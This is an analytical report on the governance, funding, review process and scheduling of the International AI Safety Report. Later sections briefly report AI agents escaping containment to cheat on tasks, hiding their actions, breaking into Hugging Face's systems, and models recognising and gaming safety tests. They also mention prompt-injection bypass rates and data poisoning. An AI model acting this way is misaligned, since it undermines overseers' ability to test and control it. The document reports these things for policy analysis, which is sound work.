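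It is also possible that nobody made the offer in 2026. The UK government states that the January 2025 edition followed the rules, so members should have had the option then. By the 2026 edition, the rules had formally expired, and that edition's description of its review does not mention differing views. The US decided not to back the 2026 text, but this does not show whether the Panel disagreed, because it is unclear whether the US objected to the content.

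### An illustration: one sentence on loss of control

The following example is an invented dispute over a real sentence from the 2026 executive summary. Bengio and colleagues discuss scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. They write that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", but add that the systems are improving in relevant areas.

Suppose a Panel member reads this in the consolidated draft and finds it too reassuring. The same paragraph explains that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The member argues that the writers therefore can't be sure current systems lack these capabilities, only that nobody has found them. The member proposes replacing "lack" with "are not known to have".

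The Secretariat puts this comment with the others. Another member may well have asked for the opposite change, arguing that the whole paragraph is speculative. The writers check the research, and the Panel discusses the sentence at a meeting.

In the simplest case, the writers accept the change and everyone is satisfied. The edition then reads "are not known to have", and readers don't learn that anyone disagreed.

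The Chair might also find compromise wording, such as "in the judgement of most experts, current systems lack the capabilities". The interim edition similarly attributed the claim to a "broad consensus". If the member can cite published research supporting the objection, the writers should describe that disagreement in the main text. Readers would then see that experts disagree, but not that a Panel member had raised the objection.

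If no compromise works, Bengio decides. He may keep the original sentence because he thinks the evidence for it is strong enough. The near-final version then goes to the Panel. If the member who objected lets the matter drop, the sentence looks as if everyone had accepted it.

Alternatively, the member can accept the offer of a footnote, which might read, "The member for [country] considers that existing tests cannot support this statement." The sentence it refers to stays as Bengio approved it. If ten other members agreed with the objection, they could ask for footnotes too. Eleven footnotes would be embarrassing, but the rules would still not require Bengio to change the sentence.

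Under the rules, readers of the finished edition can see a dispute within the Panel in only one of these outcomes, when members lose the disagreement and still care enough about it to publish it.

### What outsiders can check

The 2024 rules, the names of the reviewers and the final text are public. They show that the Secretariat consulted a wide range of organisations, but not how much those organisations changed the report. For example, an outsider can't tell how many comments OpenAI sent on the 2026 draft or how many of them the writers accepted.

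The rules don't require anyone to publish drafts, comments or the writers' responses, and the editions include none of these apart from Seoighe's notes. The rules' first principle is that the process should be "open and publicly known", and a general description of the steps arguably satisfies that. The IPCC, by contrast, publishes the review drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies after it finishes a report.

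The interim edition of the first report served as something like a public draft. It came out eight months before the full edition, so anyone can compare the two, and Bengio asked for feedback on it. The 2026 edition had no such version. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* recommended that the UN scientific panel's working groups routinely release preliminary drafts of their reports to the public before the final versions.

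If the Secretariat published every draft and review comment, companies might say less about their models, officials might clear each comment with their ministers, and journalists would quote sentences that the writers later dropped. Most of these problems would be smaller if the Secretariat released the material only after the report was published and let companies mark some comments as confidential.

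The rule that sources without peer review must be of high quality is easier to check, because the reference lists are public. In the interim edition, Bengio gave six criteria for "high quality": a source makes an original contribution, engages with the existing literature, discusses objections in good faith, describes its methods, admits their limitations, and has been influential among scientists.

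These are sensible criteria for a research paper, although a very new paper can hardly have been influential yet. The interim edition's reference list includes sources that do not meet them, such as the user documentation for the image generator Midjourney and the main research page of Anthropic's website. The criteria make no exception for citing a product page to show that a product exists, though doing so is reasonable. The list also does not show which sources the writers applied the criteria to.

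The asterisks in the list mark ties to AI companies, not a lack of peer review, so they do not solve this problem. A preprint by university researchers has no asterisk even if nobody has reviewed it. The paper on AlphaFold 3 has none either, although Google DeepMind helped to produce it, because it appeared in *Nature*. Readers have to work out from each entry whether the source is peer-reviewed. A second symbol would fix this with little extra work.

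The writers sometimes make the quality of evidence clear in the text. The Second Key Update notes, in the caption to its chart of attacks on AI models, that the developers reported the figures. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 introduction that the evidence for some risks comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Readers can check these warnings against the sources.

Nobody outside the process can do the same for the reviewers' comments. These include US feedback on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition, which might show whether the US objected to the content before it declined to back the text.

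## Hosting, staffing and paying for the report

Most of the officials who collate the Panel's comments work for the British government, which is the only government known to have paid for the report.

### The Secretariat

The UK government's 2024 rules put the Secretariat in charge of "all administrative tasks" and of delivering the report on time and to a high standard. Its staff handle the paperwork of recruiting writers, form and convene the Panel, and meet the Chair regularly. They were also to explore how the report might continue after 2024, and to try to announce a plan before the first full edition came out. British officials therefore had to consider, among other things, whether the report should stay with them.

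The 2026 edition lists 14 people in the Secretariat, nine from AISI and five from Mila. The UK government gave the same split in the First Key Update of October 2025, and 13 of the 14 names are the same.

Neither list shows who does what. One of the nine AISI staff was International Lead in April 2025, according to a contributor's profile, the Singapore Conference on AI's *Freya Hempleman* (2025). That title suggests a job spent largely on dealing with other governments. Mila's contract was for finding and paying people. AISI therefore most likely looks after the Panel and Mila looks after the writers, but nobody has published a division of labour.

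AISI is a useful place to run a report like this from because officials there can ask a nearby colleague whether a draft's interpretation of a test result is wrong. Pouget and colleagues thought that the institute's knowledgeable staff had significantly helped the interim edition, and that the United Nations would struggle to match them.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

When the UK government broke up DSIT in July 2026, it first announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, in a press release of 24 July titled *AI to power change at the heart of government*, it specified that AISI would go to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new office that combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office.

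The official announcements say the move will happen, while SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity* describes it as already done. The AI minister's job also changed. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, addresses Kanishka Narayan as a minister at both the Cabinet Office and the new business department.

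AISI is therefore now part of the Cabinet Office, and the Secretariat has presumably moved with it, though none of these documents mentions the Secretariat. Its nine staff must have moved, because their old department no longer exists, but the government could have given them other work.

The new position has advantages, because an office close to the prime minister can get other departments to cooperate, and Narayan, who wrote the British foreword to the 2026 edition, now attends Cabinet. But he also leads the AI Taskforce in the same office, which he has said will use AI to boost growth and strengthen public services. It is awkward for the staff of a report on AI's risks to share an office with a unit that promotes faster adoption of AI.

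The reorganisation may do more harm by distracting officials. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, observed that DSIT had only just got through the disruption of being created, and warned that moving its responsibilities again would bring more uncertainty and a loss of focus. Officials could then lose track of the report, a small international project with no legal basis.

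### The two contracts with Mila

The government has published notices for two contracts connected with the report, both with Mila.

| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Value | £200,000 | £720,000 |
| Covers | The interim and first full editions | The 2025/2026 report |
| Dates | Concluded 16 August 2024; no end date given | 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026 |
| Competition | None; one tender received | None; direct award |

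The first contract covers the interim edition, which came out in May 2024, but the UK government recorded the contract as concluded on 16 August, three months later. Mila had been advertising for paid writers since February. It may have worked without a contract until August, or under an earlier agreement that the government did not publish. Alternatively, an official may have entered the date of the notice, also 16 August, instead of the date of the contract.

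Bengio's two advisers began planning the 2026 edition in February 2025, almost four months before the second contract started. The two notices also don't show who paid them in between, though the first contract may still have been running.

The second contract is worth 3.6 times as much as the first. The 2026 edition had a few more writers, and the team produced two key updates in the autumn of 2025, but this hardly explains such a big increase. Perhaps the first contract covered only part of Mila's work, or the first report was produced on a small budget. Both figures are contract values, and Mila may have received different amounts.

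£720,000 is a modest sum for a book-length report. If Mila had spent it all on the 33 writers, each would have received about £22,000, and there were also copyeditors and designers to pay. Most of the writers have jobs at universities or think tanks, which presumably let them do some of the work on their normal salaries.

The two contracts together come to £920,000, a tiny sum for the British government. The two-day Bletchley Park summit cost DSIT about 30 times as much, at £27.7 million according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. AISI has put its own funding at £66 million a year. A government could easily afford to keep the report going, though few people in the Treasury would notice if it stopped.

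### Why DSIT used Mila, and why nobody else could bid

In April 2025, before it made the award, DSIT explained its choice in *International Resource* (2025), a notice of its plans. It wrote that AISI needed an outside organisation that could find, employ and pay the people required, including technical specialists to write the report, as well as graphic designers, proofreaders and copyeditors.

DSIT did not explain why AISI couldn't hire these people itself, but some reasons are fairly obvious. Many of the writers live abroad and work on the report for a limited time, which suits a research institute better than a civil service department. Writers on the government's payroll would also answer to officials, which would make it hard to present the report as independent.

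The department had two reasons for not holding a competition. It thought Mila had the technical knowledge to recruit the right experts, citing its large concentration of academic researchers in deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. It also wanted the writers to be accountable to Bengio, the Chair. Employing them through Mila, which it called "Yoshua's organisation", would link them directly to him. DSIT considered this link essential and argued no other organisation could provide it.

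The first reason is sensible but not unique to Mila. Several universities could probably have recruited these writers, particularly since the Chair chooses them.

The second is weaker. A different employer could have signed a contract requiring the writers to take instructions from Bengio. Bengio also founded LawZero the month the contract began and was no longer Mila's scientific director by the time the edition came out, yet the writing group still finished the report under him. This suggests that his authority as Chair didn't depend on his position at Mila.

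DSIT also made a more practical argument, classing the award partly as a repeat or extension of earlier services. Mila had already delivered two editions. A competition could have taken months out of a tight schedule and led to a new supplier that would have had to learn the work.

The arrangement still concentrates a lot in one place, since Bengio picks the writers and an institute he founded pays them. DSIT gave the close tie between Bengio and the institute as its reason for the award, though officials elsewhere might treat such a tie as a reason for caution. The department recorded that it had prepared a conflicts assessment, but the notice does not include it, so outsiders can't tell what the department found. DSIT also gave rivals a chance to object. It announced the plan almost four weeks before it decided, and then had to wait until after 29 May to sign, according to a second notice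 under the same title, DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) of 19 May.

The April notice also shows that a British minister extended Bengio's term. In January 2025 the government had said only that he would continue "for 2025". In the notice, DSIT described him as a "direct Ministerial Appointment" and said the Secretary of State had agreed to 12 more months so that he could deliver the 2025/2026 report. The extension probably covered that edition's publication in February 2026. Those 12 months must be over by now, so the report has no Chair unless a minister has extended the appointment again without announcing it.

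### Money since March 2026, and from elsewhere

The second contract ended on 31 March 2026, and the government does not appear to have published a notice for another. In 2025 it had announced its plans for the next edition by 23 April. DSIT still existed in April 2026, so its later abolition doesn't explain the lack of an announcement, although officials may have expected a change of prime minister and put off decisions.

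This doesn't prove that the funding has stopped. A small contract might fall below the value at which the government must publish a notice, and a grant would not appear among the procurement notices. Mila's contract may also have been extended without much publicity. But the writers have to be paid, so if the UK wants another full edition of the same size, a new contract is one of the first things to look for.

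No other government or private donor is known to have paid for the report. The front matter of the 2026 edition lists none, and the UK government stated that its first contract involved no EU funds. Canada funds Mila through its national AI strategy, and the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* shows that it extended one such agreement to 2026–27. The agreement's stated aims are to help organisations develop and use AI. The record does not connect the money to the report, so at most Canadian taxpayers help to cover Mila's running costs as the employer.

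### What the contracts leave out

The £920,000 leaves out some of the report's costs, the largest of which is probably the pay of the AISI staff in the Secretariat. The government hasn't published this figure, but if each of the nine cost £70,000 a year, including pension and office space, and worked only on the report, the total would be £630,000 a year, nearly as much as Mila's second contract.

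Thirty-two Panel members read drafts of a report of over 200 pages and attended meetings, mostly during working time paid for by the governments and universities that employ them. The outside organisations and individuals who reviewed the 2026 edition seem to have been unpaid. The notices don't show whether Bengio or the senior advisers were paid. The OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute also contributed research, and the UK government published the executive summary of the January 2025 edition in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish.

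The full cost would therefore be well above the contract values, and perhaps several times as high if it included the experts' time at consultancy rates. A new host that budgeted £720,000 would also need staff and a good deal of goodwill.

### Independence from the host

The 2026 edition carries several marks of the British government. Its copyright line reads "Crown owned", and it is numbered DSIT 2026/001 in the research series of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It directs enquiries to a DSIT email address that still contains the old name "State of Science". The Office of the Chair's press release announcing the Second Key Update in November 2025, carried by AAP, listed one media contact at Mila and one at DSIT.

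Crown ownership gives ministers little control over a published edition, because an open licence allows anyone to copy and adapt it. The government could not withdraw an edition that it regretted. Ownership might matter more before publication, if writers had to hand over their rights to a draft, but the rules don't cover this.

The report has also become slightly more separate from the UK government. The government has withdrawn its web page for the January 2025 edition and directs readers to a separate website for the report, where it says future editions will appear.

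The forewords mix science and politics more visibly. Narayan mentioned AISI and the success of the summits in his, and hoped that a shared understanding of AI would "build trust, enable adoption" and bring prosperity. That is a reasonable hope for a minister, but the forewords come before the science in a document that aims to be neutral on policy, and a hurried reader might not notice the change from the minister's views to the researchers' findings.

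The Chair has the final say, however, so British officials have no right to change a sentence. Bengio's reputation also helps him resist pressure, because he doesn't need the post. If officials pressured him, he could resign and say why, which would embarrass the government far more than the paragraph they objected to.

A host can influence the report without editing it. British ministers appoint the Chair for about a year at a time, and the government pays the writers under contracts that it has to renew for each edition. A Chair who wanted the report to continue might avoid annoying the people who decide whether it does, even if nobody asked him to. There is no sign that Bengio has done this, but this kind of pressure leaves no evidence.

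AISI also has its own interests. The report evaluates methods of testing AI models, and testing models is a large part of AISI's work. AISI also advertises its close collaborations with AI companies, which give it early access to their models. Its staff therefore have some reason to prefer a report that is positive about testing and not too critical of the companies. The nine people in the Secretariat may never think about this, but they would be well placed to act on it because they collate the Panel's comments and advise the Chair on presentation.

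### How interference would show

Some kinds of interference would leave public evidence. A writer or senior adviser might resign and blame the UK government. The government might replace Bengio soon after an edition that ministers disliked, or delay an edition until after a summit. A finding that was awkward for Britain might appear in one edition and be missing from the next, with no new research to explain the change.

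None of the report's main published critics has described anything like this. Seoighe objected to the tone, Dobbe to the technical bias, and Pouget and colleagues to the limited membership and to the UK setting the procedures by itself. That last complaint comes closest, but the UK used that power to give the Chair editorial control.

Two facts that look a bit like warning signs have more ordinary explanations. The report dropped bias from its scope a year after AISI said it would not focus on bias, but Bengio wanted the report to complement the UN panel. The money also appears to have run out after the 2026 edition, as it naturally would under a contract for one edition.

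There is also some evidence in the other direction. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that reliable safety testing before release had become harder, because models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. This finding is unflattering to AISI, which tests models before their release, yet it appears near the front of the edition. It is only weak evidence, since AISI could also use the finding to ask for a bigger budget.

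### The proposal for two reports

In January 2025, the UK government said it would host the Secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a permanent home. It said several discussions would inform the choice, including those under the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and those in the network of national AI safety institutes, but it did not list any candidates. The 2024 rules had called for a forward plan by then, and the government offered little beyond a commitment to continue hosting for the time being.

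Pouget and colleagues had already published a more detailed plan in August 2024. It came out of a workshop on the future of assessments like this one, held that July by the Carnegie Endowment and an AI governance group at Oxford. They argued that no single institution could do the whole job. Governments are more likely to accept a report they helped write, but involving them slows the work and gives them chances to weaken the findings. A broad report interests more countries but covers each subject in less depth.

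They therefore proposed two reports. The United Nations would run a process rather like the IPCC's, with governments and scientists working on the text together over several years and covering benefits as well as risks. A separate body would publish the second report, on the risks of advanced AI, at least once a year, with independent academics in charge of the content. This report would continue the British one, but with more countries involved, long-term funding and a permanent home. The two bodies might sign an agreement and share some advisers, while staying separate enough that a delay in one would not hold up the other.

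The proposal rated three possible hosts for the expert report. "Robust" here means able to continue without being distorted by political or commercial disputes among the host's members and funders.

| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
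| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The network would keep the work close to people who test the models, but in 2024 it consisted of ten countries and the EU, most of them rich and friendly with one another, and did not include China. The OECD produces technical reports every year and has experience meeting deadlines. But its 38 members are also mostly wealthy, and it generally needs all of them to agree. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, avoids much of the politics between governments, but often has to raise money for each project separately.

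Pouget and colleagues called these ratings first indications, and some now look out of date. They rated the network as strong on robustness partly because they thought its members were unlikely to disagree dramatically. Since then, the US has backed away from international work on AI safety, although it remains a member. The OECD looks somewhat better suited than before because it has joined the report's Panel and developed scenarios for the 2026 edition.

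The UK would not score very well on the same test. It has shown that it can do the work, but the department that paid for the report no longer exists.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution of 26 August 2025, a year after the proposal by Pouget and colleagues. The panel differs somewhat from what they had recommended. They wanted governments closely involved in the UN's text. They doubted that a scientist-led process at the UN would work, since it might dilute the content on risk without gaining the political support that government involvement brings. The UN chose 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. This makes the panel more like the UN's committee on radiation, which they had considered a poor model for AI. Governments help that committee's scientists with data but don't approve its reports.

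The new panel covers the proposal's broad range of subjects. Its preliminary report of July 2026 covered seven areas, according to Xinhua, including health and education, the economy, human rights, culture and child safety.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has also been much quicker than expected. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By 21 September, the panel had published an advance unedited version of a brief on the incident. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that stopping this one incident was no assurance that people could reliably keep AI agents under control. It also warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

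The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope, partly to leave broader questions to the UN. Within eight months, the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, was also writing about the narrower questions, including loss of control, one of the Safety Report's central subjects.

This weakens the case for a separate report but doesn't eliminate it. A brief on one incident is different from a review of the whole literature, and the UN panel's 40 members, who must also cover schools and farming, can't give as much space to biological weapons or model testing. The General Assembly also appoints the panel's members, so governments that dislike its conclusions will eventually get a chance to choose different people. A separate report also provides a second opinion, though a less independent one while Bengio helps to lead both.

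Merging the International AI Safety Report with the UN panel's report would save money and spare governments from reading both. Pouget and colleagues thought that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN was probably the best choice. But a merged report would still depend on a few rich funders, since the UN panel relies on them too, although this is slightly better than depending on one government.

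### What the countries have decided

As far as the public record shows, nobody has decided on a permanent home for the report. The UK has not announced one, and no candidate seems to have publicly offered to provide one. The UK's promise to keep hosting has no end date, so nobody has had to choose a permanent host.

The British government may also be losing interest in the report. In March 2026, a month after the latest edition came out, DSIT answered a parliamentary question about the UK's role in international AI safety governance. The answer, Lloyd's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described AISI's agreements with the US and Singapore and its role as coordinator of an international network on measuring and evaluating AI, but did not mention the report. It was a short answer, and Lloyd may just have had other examples to hand. By contrast, the former technology secretary sent the chair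 of the science committee a copy of the previous edition, with a letter that called it "a landmark moment for international collaboration on AI safety" (Kyle, 2025).

A new host could reuse all the published text under the open licence and could probably keep many of the reviewers. It would have to find everything else itself, including staff and money for the writers. It would also need a way to appoint the Chair, whom a British minister has chosen so far.

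## Scheduling editions and key updates and setting their scope

The UK government planned the report's timetable only as far as the end of 2024. Since then, the timing of full editions has mostly depended on the dates of international summits.

| Date | Publication | Summit that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Interim edition | Seoul, 4 days later |
| 29 January 2025 | First full edition | Paris, 12 days later |
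| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update, on capabilities and risks | None until February |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management | None until February |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full edition | New Delhi, 13 days later |

No further edition or key update appears to have come out by early December 2026, and neither Bengio nor the UK seems to have announced a third edition. As last revised on 1 June 2026, the Australian government's web page for the November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues still describes it as the second of two updates.

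### Planned dates and actual dates

In its rules of February 2024, the UK government planned to publish the first report in two versions, one in the second quarter of 2024 and one in the fourth. The interim edition was on time, but the full edition came out 29 days after the fourth quarter ended.

This delay was smaller than it looks, because the writers stopped work on 5 December, within the planned quarter. The edition appeared almost eight weeks later, so Bengio had to add his note on o3.

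The UK doesn't seem to have explained the delay, but the reason was probably the summit calendar. France had agreed at Bletchley Park to host a summit in about a year, and an edition in the last quarter of 2024 would have fit that timing. The Paris summit took place in February 2025 instead, and the edition moved with it.

### How a summit sets the deadline

A team that has to publish two weeks before a summit must plan every round of review backwards from that date. If the writers are late, the reviewers have less time, because the summit won't be postponed.

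The planning phase for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025. That left about six months to write, review and edit more than 200 pages, and some of the same people also produced two key updates during that time.

The main advantage of timing an edition to a summit is that the deadline is fixed. In a press release carried by AAP in November 2025, Bengio said that the second edition would come out in early 2026, ahead of the summit in India, and it did. A summit also brings the report readers, since ministers who are about to discuss AI have a reason to read it.

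The host governments choose the summit dates, and the gaps between summits have grown. Seoul came less than seven months after Bletchley Park, Paris about nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi twelve months after Paris. The Geneva summit will come sixteen months after New Delhi. If full editions keep following the summits, the report will come out less often while AI advances faster.

The team could instead publish every January, regardless of when the summits are held. Some editions would get less attention, but governments would know when to expect them, and a host could no longer delay the report by postponing a summit.

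### From one report to a series

The countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support one report, due before the next summit. The full edition of January 2025 arguably completed that report. Several later or more general texts support continuing after that, but none does so very strongly.

The Bletchley Declaration's aim of keeping the understanding of AI risks up to date is a reason to publish a series of reports, because a single report would go out of date. But the aim doesn't determine how often reports should come out, and governments could pursue it without this report.

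The 2024 rules come closer to planning a series of reports. The UK government set the objective of developing a shared understanding "over time", and its instructions about options beyond 2024 and "further reports" suggest that, three months after the summit, officials already expected more than one. But the instructions to explore options did not commit the government to going ahead, and other governments had not made these plans at Bletchley Park.

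In January 2025, the UK government announced that it had agreed with participating countries to keep providing the Secretariat. This is the best evidence that the report was meant to continue, since a finished report would hardly need a secretariat. But the UK does not appear to have published the agreement, and its announcement does not name the countries involved or commit anyone to an annual edition.

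In the abstract of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that the nations attending the Bletchley Park summit "mandated" the report series. In the opening pages, they write more carefully that the series "was created following" the summit, and Bengio's foreword describes the second report as building on the summit's mandate. The last two descriptions are fair, but the abstract overstates the mandate, because the 2023 statement covers a single report.

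None of the later summits seems to have settled the matter by adopting a new mandate for more editions. There were signs of approval from the hosts. Bengio's team presented its work at Seoul and Paris, and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in his foreword that the 2026 edition built on the 2023 mandate.

The UK had dropped the word "annual" from its plans for the report by the end of the Bletchley Park summit, but by October 2025 Bengio and his lead writers were calling the report annual in the title of an article. The UK thus got roughly what it had first proposed, without a published decision by the other countries to create it.

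The 2023 agreement neither authorises an annual series nor rules one out. Nobody needs permission to review published research, but a mandate gives governments a reason to nominate people, companies a reason to comment on drafts and ministers a reason to read the result. The series has done fairly well at securing this cooperation, since 32 of the Panel's 33 seats still had nominees in 2026. Its weakness is that no government has promised a third edition.

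### Why the team introduced key updates

A key update is a short report, issued between full editions, on one group of developments. In his foreword to the first key update, which the UK government published, Bengio wrote that AI was moving too quickly "for a single yearly publication to keep pace" and that important changes could happen within months, sometimes weeks.

The events of 2025 support his view. When the first full edition came out, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, were new and nobody knew how much they would matter. By October, millions of people were using them every day, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) pointed out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the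 year. On FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, it had risen from about 10% to about 25%.

Bengio and colleagues also cited a study of the length of tasks AI systems could complete on their own, measured by how long a human would need. In January, the best systems succeeded half the time on tasks of about 40 minutes in software engineering and related research. By August, the best systems had the same success rate on tasks of over two hours. A minister relying on the January edition in August would have had badly outdated information about what AI could do unaided.

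The First Key Update covered these advances and what they meant for biological risks, cyberattacks and human oversight of AI. Six weeks later, the Second Key Update covered what people were doing about the risks. It reported that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, more than twice as many as a year before. It also reported that attackers who hid instructions in a model's input could get past its safeguards about half the time if they had ten tries, and that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave in response to particular prompts.

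Together, the two updates follow the order of the 2026 edition, which goes from capabilities to risks and then to risk management. Bengio and colleagues left the question of how society can absorb harms that get past the technical safeguards for "the forthcoming 2026 International AI Safety Report". The updates were therefore partly early versions of chapters that the team was writing anyway. This used the writers' time efficiently and gave governments some of the evidence two or three months early.

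### How the team makes a key update

The Second Key Update credits 13 writers, including the two lead writers, compared with 33 for the full edition that followed. It also lists 23 senior advisers, nearly all of the group that advised on the 2026 edition. It has two main parts, while the full edition has 16 numbered sections in three chapters. It still cites 73 sources by page 11.

Members of the Panel gave technical feedback, so they presumably saw a draft, but Bengio and colleagues do not say whether the Panel met to discuss it, how long members had to comment, or whether they could have differing views printed.

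The UK wrote the 2024 rules before anyone had proposed key updates, so it is unclear whether an update requires Panel meetings. A strict reader might require two for each update, as for the full edition. The two updates would then have added four meetings in a few months, which is a lot to ask of people with other jobs.

The publicity made the updates look more like full editions than they were. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the first update kept the report's "expert input, and backing of 30 countries", as well as the backing of the UN, the EU and the OECD. PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* repeats the figure of over 100 independent experts, which a journalist could easily think refers to the update.

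The Australian government's page for the Second Key Update by Bengio and colleagues names four Australian organisations as contributors, including the Gradient Institute and Good Ancestors Policy, but the update credits none of them. They may have commented on it without being named, or officials may have listed everyone who helped with any part of the report.

### When key updates come out

If key updates are meant to keep governments informed between full editions, the two published so far were oddly timed. The first appeared eight and a half months after the January 2025 edition. The second came within six weeks of the first, and the new full edition followed ten weeks later. Governments therefore got three publications in under four months after getting none for most of the year.

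Ten months have passed since the February 2026 edition, which is longer than the wait that led to the first update. By Bengio's reasoning, another update is overdue. The end of Mila's contract in March 2026 may explain why none has appeared, since the writers need funding, but the apparent end of Bengio's term and AISI's move could also have delayed it.

The team could avoid such gaps by fixing dates in advance, perhaps one update in spring and one in autumn. It could also publish whenever something important happens, as the UN's scientific panel did with its brief on the break-in at Hugging Face. Such a brief reaches ministers while they are still thinking about the event. But it gives reviewers very little time, and someone, presumably the Chair under the present arrangement, has to decide which events are important enough.

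### From frontier AI to general-purpose AI

The UK limited the report to frontier AI in the 2023 statement. Bengio changed the scope to general-purpose AI in the interim edition of May 2024. The two terms overlap, but the change allowed the report to cover ordinary chatbots and image generators that were far less advanced than frontier systems. Many existing harms came from such systems, and the interim edition covered biased decisions and disinformation as well as loss of control.

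The January 2025 edition covered the same subject in more depth. In the foreword, published by the UK government, Bengio listed the changes since the interim edition, including a discussion of open-weight models and more attention to gaps in the evidence. Dobbe put the edition's length at nearly 300 pages. He disliked its technical approach but thought its scope reflected a "broad lens on planetary crises".

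The report's name and subject have both changed, and the new name doesn't make the subject clearer. The name adopted in January 2025 is easier to remember than the previous one, but it drops the word "advanced", and a year later the team narrowed the report to the most advanced systems.

The year in an edition's title can also mislead. Except for Bengio's late note, the 2025 edition covers research only up to early December 2024, and most of what is new in the 2026 edition happened in 2025. Readers who want to know the state of AI in a given year will generally find it in the next year's edition.

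### Emerging risks and what the team dropped

The 2026 edition focuses on emerging risks and so leaves out several subjects. Bengio and colleagues name four of them in a footnote: bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The edition also has no section on the concentration of the AI market in a few companies or on the gap between countries in AI research, though the 2025 edition had sections on both. Vaishnaw nevertheless wrote in his foreword that the 2026 edition reviewed the concentration of power.

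Bengio wanted to complement other work, such as the UN panel's, and argued that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, as it is with frontier AI. This is a good argument, because governments have other sources on copyright and privacy, including their own regulators and courts, but far fewer on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Carnegie Endowment had made a similar case in 2024 for a separate report on advanced AI, citing the speed of change, the possible scale of the effects and the difficulty of the science.

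Leaving subjects to the UN panel created a timing problem. The UN created the panel only after the team had finished planning the 2026 edition, and the panel's preliminary report did not come out until July 2026. According to Xinhua, that report covered environmental implications and human rights. For the five months before that, the latest International AI Safety Report had left these subjects to a body that had not published anything.

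The UN panel's report did not fill the whole gap. Mila says the panel found the evidence on AI's environmental footprint too uneven for firm conclusions. A minister deciding on a new data centre will not get a clear answer from either body. The 2026 edition would probably have faced the same problem, but the 2025 edition had covered the subject, and a regular section would at least have shown whether the research was improving.

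### Where the line falls

Defining emerging risks by the frontier of AI capabilities doesn't really explain which subjects stayed in the report and which went.

The 2026 edition covers AI-generated sexual images in its section on AI-generated content and criminal activity. In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and open-weight models generally lag behind the frontier. This is a terrible harm and a good reason to keep the section, but it is a poor example of a risk that arises at the frontier. The report also kept its coverage of jobs, though an employer can replace people with a fairly ordinary model.

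Progress at the frontier could, however, make privacy worse. An AI agent that reads a person's email and acts on their behalf has far more chances to leak something than a chatbot that answers questions. One could therefore argue for keeping privacy on the same grounds as jobs. The team presumably also considered how severe each risk was and who else covered it, but the published definition doesn't mention either factor.

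Bengio and colleagues support their focus by citing the Bletchley Declaration's warning that particular safety risks arise at the frontier. They acknowledge that the declaration also recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so a Chair who wanted a broader report could quote it too. The separate 2023 statement, with its "narrowly defined scope", supports the 2026 decision better.

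Nobody seems to have published a detailed objection to the narrowing. The closest are two older criticisms, Seoighe's request for more on human rights and Dobbe's complaint about the unexplained list of risks. Both apply more strongly to the 2026 edition, which has a shorter list. Most people may have accepted the division of work with the UN, and those who care most about bias and copyright may have stopped expecting this report to help.

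### How a year of work fell behind events

The 2026 edition's treatment of loss of control shows how the timetable affects the text. Planning began in February 2025, and the edition came out twelve months later. Its executive summary contained the judgement that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks.

The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, five months after publication. In September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that agents built by leading companies had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and launched coordinated cyberattacks.

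Despite these events, the February judgement may have been correct for the systems of that time, since an agent that breaks out of a test is still some way from one that nobody can stop. But by August, the executive summary's reassuring sentence about "current systems" was out of date.

Seventeen months passed between the start of planning and the break-in. Even if the team had done all its work in half the time, an edition for the New Delhi summit would still have come out in February. A key update in August or September could have covered the incident. Without one, governments that rely on this report may have to wait until the next full edition to read its account of the incident. If that edition comes out just before the Geneva summit, they will have waited about eleven months.

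Smaller facts go out of date in the same way. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. (The two-hour figure from October 2025 is higher because it counts tasks that the systems finish only half the time.) Tripling in a year means doubling in less than eight months, so even if progress had not sped up, agents would have been reliably completing some hour-long tasks by about the end of September 2026.

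### The next edition

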